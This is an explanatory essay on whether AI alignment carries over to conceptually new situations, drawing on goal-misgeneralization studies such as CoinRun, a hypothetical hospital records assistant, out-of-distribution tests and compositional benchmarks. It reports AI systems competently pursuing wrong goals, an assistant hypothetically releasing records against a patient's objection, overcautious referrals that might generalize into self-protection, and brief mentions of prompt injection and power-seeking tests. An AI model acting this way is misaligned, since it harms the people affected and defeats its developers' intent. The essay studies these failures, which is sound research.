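# Testing whether AI alignment generalizes to new concepts, not only to new examples

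## What does it mean to ask whether alignment generalizes?

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it behaves as the people responsible for it intend. Developers train systems to behave this way using examples, but the examples cover far fewer situations than the systems will encounter. Alignment generalization is the extent to which a system trained to behave well in some situations also behaves well in others. Most current research studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some older work used small agents that played video games.

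### From raw text to good behaviour

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text and other material through a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts how each text continues, and the training procedure adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in the same style, and it continues a threatening letter as readily as a recipe.

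Good behaviour comes mostly from post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a chosen set of examples, such as conversations with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a reward signal, often based on human preferences, makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification.

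Large developers write down what counts as a good answer in what researchers call an alignment target. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as examples. Anthropic's post *Claude's new constitution*, which accompanied the document in January 2026, explains how the constitution is used to produce training data. Claude generates conversations to which the constitution is relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on all of these.

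So the model learns from a sample of cases, however carefully someone worded the document. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) concede in *Claude's Constitution* that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", and they prefer to cultivate judgment, partly because they expect it to generalize better. They also worry that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, the lesson might generalize, making Claude care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Much of the constitution's approach depends on this forecast about generalization.

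Other approaches rest on similar forecasts. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) states the common assumption that a model trained on desirable behaviours will generalize from them and also behave desirably in relevant real-world situations. Developers can't check this by listing all the situations. A hospital assistant, for example, will get oddly phrased requests that its developer never imagined, under rules that changed last month. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes standard training as relatively reliable on the kinds of cases used in training and hard to predict on others. It adds that behaviour can go wrong in those other cases without any deception by the model.

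### Distribution shift and held-out tests

The usual check on a trained model is a held-out test, in which you train the model on some of the cases and test it on the rest. If the split is random, both sets come from the same distribution, which means they have roughly the same mix of cases. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write this as $P_{tr}(X,Y) = P_{te}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the correct output, and the subscripts stand for training and test. A distribution shift is any departure from that equality. A case is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source or distribution than the training cases.

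These definitions are very broad. A recommender system trained on American users and then used in other countries faces a shift, as does an image classifier trained on photographs and then given paintings. The definitions also cover changes in the proportions of familiar cases and changes in the correct answer to an old question (concept shift). A case can therefore be out-of-distribution without containing any idea that was missing from training. How far out-of-distribution it is depends on how one measures distance. Yu and colleagues note that no model can generalize to test cases that bear no resemblance to its training data. Whether a model generalizes is not a definite question unless one specifies the shift.

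Alignment researchers choose their distribution shifts with some care. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents look for fixes to known faults, and each held-out test must involve the same mechanism of failure as the practice material but draw on a different distribution. For power-seeking, the held-out cases are unused games from the same collection of text adventures, and for hallucination they come from another dataset. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, the test changes the format and has the model act as an agent. Such tests can catch a fix that only works on its practice material, and they don't need to contain any concept that the model lacks to do so.

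The phrase "alignment generalization" has no single settled meaning in this literature. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), it refers to how a model behaves on more than 50 independent benchmarks after developers reward beneficial behaviour in a separate set of realistic situations, which is close to the broad sense given above. Liu and colleagues use it more narrowly for how training a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on values not used in the training. If the model's average score on one of these other values, on a scale from 0 to 1, was $a$ before training and $a'$ after it, their measure is $(a'-a)/(1-a)$ for a rise and $(a'-a)/a$ for a fall. A result of 0.5 means that training on one value closed half of the gap between the model's score on another value and the maximum score. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment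 via Generalization*, ask whether success on the requirements used for training extends to requirements the system has not encountered.

A new value or requirement can apply to familiar situations, though. One can also keep the requirement the same and change the situation until the requirement's wording no longer fits neatly.

### Misunderstanding a case and mishandling it

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that its developer trained never to release a patient's records without that patient's consent. A patient withdraws consent in a letter written in Portuguese, and the assistant releases the records anyway. This is a failure of capability if the assistant misread the letter, and a failure of alignment if it understood the letter well enough to translate it on request but still released the records. The harm to the patient is the same either way, but more practice in Portuguese would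 fix only the failure of capability.

Better comprehension can even make a system's behavior worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) considers a system that plans using a model of how the world works and a model of what is worth achieving. If its model of what is worth achieving is biased, a more accurate model of the world makes it better at achieving the wrong goal.

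*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent that failed in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order it did not know at the start, and in training there was often an expert bot to follow. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered capably around the obstacles and followed that bot. It kept following despite repeated penalties, although it could observe its own past rewards, and it usually scored lower than it would have by standing still.

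Shah and colleagues call the capable kind of error goal misgeneralization. Under their definition, which applies to any learning system, a model in the new setting has the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The model need not contain an explicit representation of a goal, or anything like a desire. It is harder to define when a model "has the abilities". Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, through a better prompt or some extra training, gets it to do the task well. For a language model, an easier test is a comprehension check, which asks about the case separately from asking the model to act on it.

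### CoinRun

The standard illustration of goal misgeneralization comes from a video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles, and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and a generator produces as many different levels as needed.

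Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. Then they put the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The researchers also tried a level whose end wall let agents through. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it kept going, so the agents had not learned to go to the wall.

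Raw scores in this experiment can mislead, because an agent that runs to the right hits many coins by accident. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin invisible, the agent earned nearly the same reward. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference. Someone who saw only the 59% might have concluded that the agent had partly learned to collect coins.

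Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that lacks capability by comparing two explanations of its path $\tau$. The path could come from a goal-directed agent pursuing some reward, or from a "device", a fixed policy that nobody optimized for anything. They call the behavior goal misgeneralization when reward is low and yet $p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau)$ on average. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong goal came from an agent, and 0.0674 for a path that showed a failure of capability. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

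Agents missed the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, but the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves many features of the world fixed. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurant tables whenever its user wanted to see friends. Its developers would not have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

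CoinRun is weak evidence about current language models. The agents were small networks with no knowledge of anything outside the game, and Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are little evidence of how often such failures happen in practice. Later research tries to prevent or predict these failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods on levels where the true goal and its proxy lead to different behaviour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict which goal an agent will pursue from its training history, though still in a deliberately simple setting. The reasoning behind the CoinRun example has held up better than its realism. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that two goals may be behaviourally indistinguishable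 during training and still differ out of distribution.

Alignment failed in the CoinRun test even though the agent faced no new concepts. It had encountered coins, walls and monsters thousands of times before, and only the coin's position had changed.

### Four cases for the hospital assistant

Suppose the hospital assistant does well on ordinary held-out requests, refusing when the patient's consent is missing and helping when it is present. Its training requests all came from one hospital, and each concerned at most a few dozen patients. Evaluators could then test it on four further cases.

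In Case A, the assistant is used at another hospital, where the forms look different and the staff use other abbreviations, but "patient", "record" and "consent" keep their meanings. Models do sometimes fail when the setting changes like this. Shah and colleagues cite a system for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays that was more likely to report the disease when the image came from a hospital with sicker patients. The assistant might similarly have learned to look for the first hospital's consent stamp.

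Case B combines familiar factors in a way the assistant never saw in training. It has seen emergencies, proxies (people with the legal authority to consent on a patient's behalf), and requests in foreign languages. Here, an unconscious patient's proxy calls from abroad, speaking a foreign language, while the surgeons wait. Researchers call success on such cases compositional generalization.

In case C, a research group requests the records of a million patients. The number is far beyond anything in training, but the old concepts still describe the request completely and the rule still applies, so the assistant needs a million consents. Handling this correctly is within-domain extrapolation. An assistant could still get it wrong, for instance by accepting one signature from the hospital's director for all of them.

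Case D is a memory implant that two people share. The device stores memories for both of them, the hospital keeps its log as a medical record, and nothing in the log separates one person's memories from the other's. One of them signs a release and the other objects. The rule refers to "that patient's consent", but "the patient" no longer identifies one person. Perhaps both must agree, or perhaps each may release the parts they experienced, if anyone could tell which those are. Either answer adds something to the rule. A case has conceptual novelty when nobody can describe it adequately for the decision at hand using the concepts available in training. The implant may be such a case, though a sceptic could reply that it is only joint ownership in an odd setting and so belongs with case B.

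If the assistant releases the log, it may not have understood how the implant works, or it may have understood and disregarded the person who objected. It is also possible that people have not yet settled what the right response would be, a problem that hardly arises with the new hospital or the million records.

The question is whether success on A to C predicts success on D. Imagine one assistant that learned to protect people from disclosures they have not agreed to, and another that learned to check whether a valid form carries a name that also appears on the record. With suitable paperwork, both score perfectly on A, B and C. On the shared implant, the form-checker releases the log because one of the two names matches. This thought experiment doesn't show which assistant real training tends to produce. If it is usually the protective one, good results on A to C would help predict results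 on D.

Evaluators care about this question because cases like A, B and C are the ones they can write today, in quantity, with answers that most people accept. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" for capabilities. Results in tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests miss much of the complexity of real tasks. If success on familiar concepts carries over to new ones, existing alignment tests also provide evidence about situations they don't include. If it doesn't, a model could pass all of them and its developer would still know very little about how it will treat the first two people who share an implant. The answer affects how long a hospital can leave such an assistant running without testing it again, and whether it should retest the assistant when a new technology arrives.

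## How can we tell whether a test case lies inside or outside what a model was trained on?

One common geometric answer describes each case by a list of numbers and treats it as a point in a space with one axis per number. A new case is interpolated if it lies in the convex hull of the training cases, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all, and extrapolated if it lies outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, adopt this definition to argue against the conclusions people usually draw from it.

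In two dimensions, you can find the hull by sticking a pin in each training point and letting a rubber band snap around the pins. Suppose you describe each request to the hospital assistant by the number of patients it concerns and the number of days since they signed their consent. Suppose also that training contained only three requests, at (1, 0), (39, 0) and (20, 300). The rubber band makes a triangle. A request for 20 patients with consent that is 100 days old lies inside, because (20, 100) is the average of the three corners. In general, a point $x$ is in the hull of the training points $x_i$ if

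$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

A request for a million patients (case C) lies far outside the triangle. A request for 39 patients with consent that is 300 days old is also outside, although each number occurs in training. The shared memory implant (case D) is inside if the hospital enters it as two patients with a release signed five days ago, even though neither axis measures what makes that case difficult.

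*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) states the usual expectation that a model can probably interpolate between known points inside the hull but will likely have to extrapolate outside it. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) still relies on this expectation when it predicts that language models will fail catastrophically when asked for scientific data at parameter settings outside the hull. In an experiment with a handful of parameters, some settings fall inside the hull and others fall outside, but the raw inputs of a modern model don't divide this way.

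### Why nearly every new case falls outside

A point is outside the convex hull of the training data if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction. This is unlikely with two axes, but with a thousand there are so many independent directions that almost every new point is more extreme than all the training points in at least one of them.

Balestriero and colleagues state the result for $N$ training points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lands inside the training points' convex hull goes to 0 if $N < 2^{d/2}/d$ and to 1 if $N > 2^{d/2}/d$. This threshold is 3.2 points for 10 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. The theorem only describes what happens as $d$ goes to infinity, so the threshold can be meaningless when $d$ is small. The figure for 10 dimensions is absurd, since three points form a triangle,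 which has no volume in a ten-dimensional ball.

The second half of the stated theorem is also wrong, and correcting it strengthens the argument. The older result behind it concerns how many points one can draw before some point lands inside the hull of the others, but covering a typical new point takes far more. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, prove that the threshold for a ball is around $d^{(d+1)/2}$ points. They also give the threshold for points that follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), and Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, report the threshold for a solid cube. These results are also limits, so the figures for 10 dimensions are only rough.

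| Spread of the training points | Points needed | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, as Balestriero and colleagues state it | $2^{d/2}/d$ | 3.2 | $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Ball, corrected | $d^{(d+1)/2}$ | 316,000 | $10^{101}$ |
| Solid cube | $2.139^d$ | 2,000 | $10^{33}$ |
| Gaussian | $e^{d/2}$ | 148 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ |

Real images behave similarly. A small colour image from CIFAR consists of 3,072 numbers, and a larger one from ImageNet consists of 150,528. Balestriero and colleagues found that the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they considered more pixels, and became negligible well before they included the whole image. They then tested the internal activations of a trained image classifier, using a layer with 512 activations. With 10 random activations, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull. With 20, the share was between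 21% and 52% depending on the collection, and with 30 it was between 0% and 14%. The Gaussian formula gives thresholds of about 22,000 points for 20 dimensions and 3.3 million for 30. The training sets had between 50,000 and a million images, so a sharp drop in this range is roughly what we would expect.

These test images came from the same collections as the training images, and classifiers handle such images well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same point, that for data with many real degrees of freedom even ordinary generalization requires extrapolation in this sense. On raw inputs, then, the shared implant and the most routine request both fall outside the hull, so the definition makes no distinction that an evaluator cares about. Measuring how far outside a case lies is a little better. By the measure in *Deep Learning Generalization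 and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), the CIFAR-10 test images require extrapolation of about 27% of the hull's diameter, though this is still a distance between pixel values.

### The same images in a smaller space

If three towns lie along a curved coast road, the middle town is between the other two by road but not on the straight line that joins them on a map. Straightening the road would put it on that line.

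*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) compresses a layer of 128 activations from small image classifiers using an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, only about half were inside, so the two groups could be compared. Closeness to a training image mattered more for accuracy than being inside the hull. The classifiers tended to label images close to a training image correctly even outside the hull, and made more errors on images far from any training image even inside it.

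*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolation by the hull definition but close to interpolation on the curved surface where the data lie. This seems correct, so whether a test case is "inside" depends on the space used to represent it. The same photograph can be outside the training data when represented by its pixels or by 512 activations, but inside when compressed to eight numbers.

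### Distance, sub-groups and named factors

Evaluators can replace the hull with distance or density in representation space. They run each case through the model, record its activations, and measure how close the training cases are or how densely they fill the surrounding region. Both measures are continuous, and distance seems to be relevant to alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an average correlation of about −0.73 between a prompt's distance from harmful fine-tuning data and how badly the fine-tuned model responds to it. The evaluator needs access to the activations and a representative sample of the training data, and has to choose a layer, a distance measure and a cut-off, each of which can change whether a case counts as inside or outside.

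*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) defines interpolation and extrapolation for whole mixes of cases instead of single cases. If an assistant's training requests came from an emergency ward and an outpatient clinic, any mixture of the two counts as interpolation, such as 80% emergency and 20% outpatient. If $p^e$ is the distribution of cases in group $e$, these mixtures are all the sums $\sum_e \lambda_e p^e$ whose weights $\lambda_e$ are at least 0 and add up to 1. For extrapolation, the paper adopts a proposal from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*. The weights still add up to 1, but each can go as low as $-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the mix could be 110% emergency and −10% outpatient. There may be no real set of requests with that mix, so the weights apply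 to error rates instead. An assistant that errs on 10% of emergency requests and 2% of outpatient ones would have an extrapolated error of $1.1 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 2 = 10.8$ percent.

This precision allows proofs. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a game in which a learner meets a new mix of groups in every round and then updates. They show that extrapolation is exponentially harder than interpolation computationally, but not much harder statistically. They also show that no method does better in the worst case than ordinary training, which minimizes average error on the data seen so far, or a noisy version of it. But the evaluator has to know the groups beforehand, and reweighting only reuses cases from those groups. If neither the emergency ward nor the clinic has ever seen a shared implant, for example, no reweighting of their cases will produce one.

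A different approach is to name the factors that vary and record the range of each in training. In *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) built visual puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to D" out of green squares that differ in brightness, size and position. Each factor has 42 levels. They trained networks on small, dim squares in the upper left, using the lowest seven levels of every factor, and tested them on five other regions, each farther from the training range than the one before. If a network fails in the last region, we know exactly how the squares there differ from the training squares. The approach also applies to outputs. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal and Netanyahu (2025) train models to predict property values higher than any in the training data.

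Named factors suit case C very well, because the number of patients is an obvious factor to count. But someone has to have thought of the relevant factor, and a list written before shared implants existed would probably omit the number of people whose memories are in a record.

### Seven hundred tests on materials

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran an unusually thorough check in materials science of whether tests that look hard to people really fall outside the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, they ran over 700 tasks in which they left one group of materials out of training and then tested on it. A group might be every material containing a certain element, every material with an element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a certain kind of symmetry. The materials came from three databases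 with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries. In most of the analysis, the models predicted formation energy, the energy a compound takes up or releases when it forms from its elements.

The researchers compared five models. Two were collections of decision trees that used hand-designed features, and one was a neural network that worked from electron density. The fourth was ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds. The fifth was a language model that takes written descriptions of crystals as input, which they ran on fewer tasks because training it took a lot of computation. They scored predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

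Most of the tests were easy. When the researchers left out one element at a time from the middle-sized database, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tasks, and one of the much simpler tree models did so on 68%. When they left out one symmetry group (a "space group") at a time, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 every time.

A model can predict the energies of magnesium compounds without having seen any magnesium. Most of these models describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so a missing element is a new point among familiar ones. The language model instead treats each element's symbol as a separate word, which Li and colleagues suggest as a possible reason it did worst on most of the missing-element tasks despite good scores on ordinary held-out materials. If they are right, the same test was conceptually harder for the language model than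 for models that describe elements by their properties.

Li and colleagues therefore distinguish two senses of "out-of-distribution". A test set is statistically out-of-distribution if the distribution of at least one attribute differs from the training set. It is representationally out-of-distribution if its cases lie outside the region that the training data occupy in representation space. All 700 tasks are statistically out-of-distribution. To check the representational sense, the researchers took a model's embeddings (its activations for each material) and reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP. They then estimated the density of training data at each test point by placing a small bell curve on every training point and adding up the curves. They counted a test case as outside the training region if this density was below 0.001.

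One test that was considered hard used structures with five or more elements. Earlier work had trained models on structures with up to four elements and had presented their success on this test as an emergent ability of large deep learning models. Li and colleagues found that 92% of these structures were inside the training region, and that the error on the test structures was even lower than on ordinary held-out structures.

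The real failures mostly involved hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. When the researchers left oxygen out of the smallest database, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside the training region, and ALIGNN's $R^2$ on them was close to 0. On the few that fell inside, it was above 0.9. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true values, at 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. An analysis of the errors pointed to chemistry rather than crystal structure as the cause, because these elements bond in ways the models had not learned from the other elements.

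More training often didn't reduce the error on these elements and sometimes increased it. With fluorine left out, one tree model's error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds of training and then rose, while its error on ordinary held-out materials kept falling. With hydrogen left out of the largest database, going from ten thousand to a million training structures made ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. But more data steadily reduced the error on structures with five or more elements, so a developer who tracked only the easy tests would have concluded that scale was solving the problem.

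There is some reason to doubt the 92%. Every corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the others, but when Balestriero and colleagues flattened the corners with eight popular techniques, many appeared to lie among the rest. UMAP was not one of the eight, but it is also designed to preserve local neighbourhoods, so it may make test cases look more familiar than they are. The low error on the structures with five or more elements is better evidence that they were familiar, because it doesn't depend on the picture. Li and colleagues also admit that density and error don't match perfectly from one material to the next.

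### Distance in the model's own features

Every measure in representation space has another weakness, which better flattening cannot fix. A network can discard information that didn't help it in training. If two cases differ only in discarded information, they produce the same activations, so the distance between them is zero.

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, provide the best evidence that this happens in practice. They trained ALIGNN and three other graph networks on five property-prediction tasks, each time excluding a group of materials such as carbides or cubic crystals. They then tested whether 15 measures, such as distance and density, could distinguish the embeddings of the excluded group from those of ordinary held-out materials. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random case from the excluded group as more unusual than a random ordinary one. The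 best measure averaged 0.531, where chance is 0.5.

To check whether the measure was missing information present in the embeddings, the researchers trained classifiers on the embeddings, using labels that showed which materials belonged to the missing group. On two of the five tasks the classifiers averaged about 0.60, so those embeddings contained at least some of the difference between the groups. On the other three they averaged between 0.49 and 0.50, even where the groups differed substantially in chemical composition. That difference was present in the input, but the classifiers could not detect it in the embeddings. One of these three tasks was to predict how strongly a material resists compression. The average stiffness of the bonds and the density may be enough for that, in which case the network could make the prediction without preserving the details of the composition.

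This is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings. In the 153 of 264 settings where predictions got worse on the missing group, the best measure did better the more the predictions worsened. Distance can thus give some warning that a network will perform poorly on the task it was trained for, but it is much less useful for detecting a difference that never mattered to that task.

A large distance also has limits, because a network can place a case far from its training data without representing what is different about it. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 scientific models, many of them trained on crystals and similar materials. Large, complex molecules landed far from the cluster of familiar materials, but nearly all the models represented them in similar, impoverished ways that lacked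 key features needed to describe them accurately. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a simpler example, using a space built from how a network's output responds to changes in its weights. The handwritten digits used in training formed clear clusters in that space, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed tangled together.

Case D shows why this matters for alignment. Each record in the hospital assistant's training data belonged to a single patient. Distinguishing records by how many people's experiences they contain would never have improved an answer, so training did not push the network to learn this distinction. Suppose the assistant's features are whether an item is a medical record, whether there is a signed release, and whether the name on the release appears in the record. The values are all yes for the shared implant's log, as they are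 for thousands of ordinary releases, so an evaluator who measures density in that feature space will classify the log as familiar.

These are the features of the assistant that only learned to check forms. The protective assistant might well have features that respond to the second person's objection, and these would move the log further from the ordinary cases. The measure would then flag the log for the protective assistant but not for the form-checker, which is the one that releases it.

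A current language model was trained on text about joint bank accounts, conjoined twins and diaries two people kept together, so it probably has features that set the implant apart. This weakens the objection, but distances in such a model can also be large for irrelevant reasons. A new brand of insulin pump might be far from all earlier records because its name and log format are unfamiliar, even though it has one wearer and the consent rule applies unchanged.

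Evaluators could measure distance in a different model's features, or in a list of features written by people. With the list, they could detect that the implant case is new only if one of the features was the number of people whose memories a record contains, and whoever added that feature would already have noticed what is new about the case.

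## Do new combinations of familiar concepts count as new?

Case B combines an emergency, a proxy and a foreign language in one request, and the hospital assistant has only encountered them separately. You can describe the request fully in words that fit the training cases, but it may not resemble any one of them, so by distance from those cases it could look as new as the shared memory implant. Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can handle such combinations, and the dispute has produced tests with unusually clear rules about what counts as unseen.

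### From systematicity to SCAN

Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* uses this example to introduce systematicity, the idea that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two accounts of the mind. On the classical account, thoughts have parts that combine like the words of a sentence, so a mind that can form one of these thoughts has everything it needs to form the other. Connectionists model the mind as a network of simple units, and nothing in such a network guarantees that a mind with one ability has the other. Much of the later debate was about whether a network could be systematic without simply imitating a classical system.

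In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) addressed the dispute experimentally with a dataset called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands in a language of 13 words. A network reads each command and must write the one correct sequence of actions. In one split, the training data includes "jump" only on its own, while the other verbs appear in every construction.

| Set | Command | Correct actions |
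|---|---|---|
| Training | jump | JUMP |
| Training | run twice | RUN RUN |
| Training | walk opposite left and run twice | LTURN LTURN WALK RUN RUN |
| Test | jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| Test | jump opposite left and run twice | LTURN LTURN JUMP RUN RUN |

Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks that were then standard for language. When they split the commands at random, the best version got 99.8% of the test commands right. On the "jump" split, the best got 1.2%. On a third split, where the networks trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that need 24 to 48, the best got 20.8%.

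It is debatable whether "jump" was a familiar part when the network failed on it. Inside the network, "run" was close to "look" and "walk", but "jump" had no close neighbors. Training had included the word without teaching the network that it belongs with the other verbs. The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%, apparently because training also showed the left-turn action in context, in commands like "walk left". Adding 32 different composed "jump" commands to the training set raised the "jump" score to 88.4%.

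*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the SCAN test does not necessarily require strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) introduced splits that recombine well-practised words, as in "jump around right", and found considerably more generalization. It still concluded, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), that the networks do not learn compositionally.

### What makes a combination test fair

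Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, give the set-up that these tests share. There is a set of primitives $\mathcal{P}$, such as "jump" and "turn left", and a set of rules $\mathcal{R}$ for combining them, such as "do the first, then the second". A type of combination is a choice of primitives together with a rule, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of such types. A fair test meets three conditions:

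$$\mathcal{C}_{train} \cap \mathcal{C}_{test} = \emptyset, \qquad \mathcal{P}_{test} \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{train}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{test} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{train}.$$

Training includes every primitive and every rule, but none of the test combinations. For case B, one of the rules would be that a proxy's consent counts as the patient's.

Fu and Liu fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on SCAN. The models scored 69% and 78% on the "turn left" split but only 12% and 18% on the length split. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the whole answer raised both to at most about 23% on the length split. Both models date from 2024 and had to write out the actions directly. A current frontier model could presumably write a short program that implements SCAN's rules, so the low scores are evidence about how networks generalize from examples, not about what AI can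 do. The length split is closer to case C (the million records) than to case B, because it tests longer sequences of the same actions.

### What the training data has to cover

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built artificial tasks from interchangeable modules. Each module is a table of weights, and adding up a few of them gives a small network whose behaviour is the task. The number of tasks grows much faster than the number of modules, since 16 modules give 560 combinations of three and 32 modules give 4,960. The researchers trained ordinary networks on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

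Results on the unseen tasks improved with more training tasks and with larger networks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, $R^2$ was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six ways of specifying the task, including one that gave the network only a few worked examples. The number of training tasks needed for success grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

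The training tasks had to include every module, and no group of modules could appear only with each other. Suppose that in the assistant's training, emergencies came up only with proxies, and research requests only with foreign languages. Several policies could then fit all the training cases but handle an emergency call in a foreign language differently. Redhardt and colleagues prove that this happens in their tasks whatever kind of network is trained. Scores also fell when some modules appeared rarely, but not when a few were very common.

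More data of the same kind can't repair such gaps. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognize two properties of an image, such as its colour and shape, using some pairs of values for training and the rest for testing. With three values of each property and one training pair per value, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on the unseen pairs after the number of images was quadrupled. Each colour came with only one shape, so a network could infer the shape from the colour. As in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end, the two properties never varied separately in the training data.

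Seeing more of the grid helped much more. With fewer than a tenth of the pairs in training, accuracy on unseen pairs was at chance level. With a quarter to three quarters it reached 60–80%, and above that it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. In that last range, the activations for an image were close to a colour part plus a shape part. If this holds exactly, you can work out an unseen blue square from three images the network has seen:

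$$\text{blue square} = \text{blue circle} + \text{red square} - \text{red circle}.$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that with perfectly additive representations, two training pairs per value are enough to classify all the other pairs correctly. The pairs must also connect all the values, as in Redhardt and colleagues' second condition. If red and blue came only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with stars and triangles, the summed representations would not determine how to classify a red star.

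Large pretrained image models have part of this structure. CLIP and DINOv2 exceeded 90% on some properties from two pairs per value, but neither was reliable on all of them. A model used in a hospital can't be trained on three quarters of all the combinations of circumstances, so its ability to handle new ones depends heavily on how far pretraining has already separated the relevant concepts.

### New maps and longer routes

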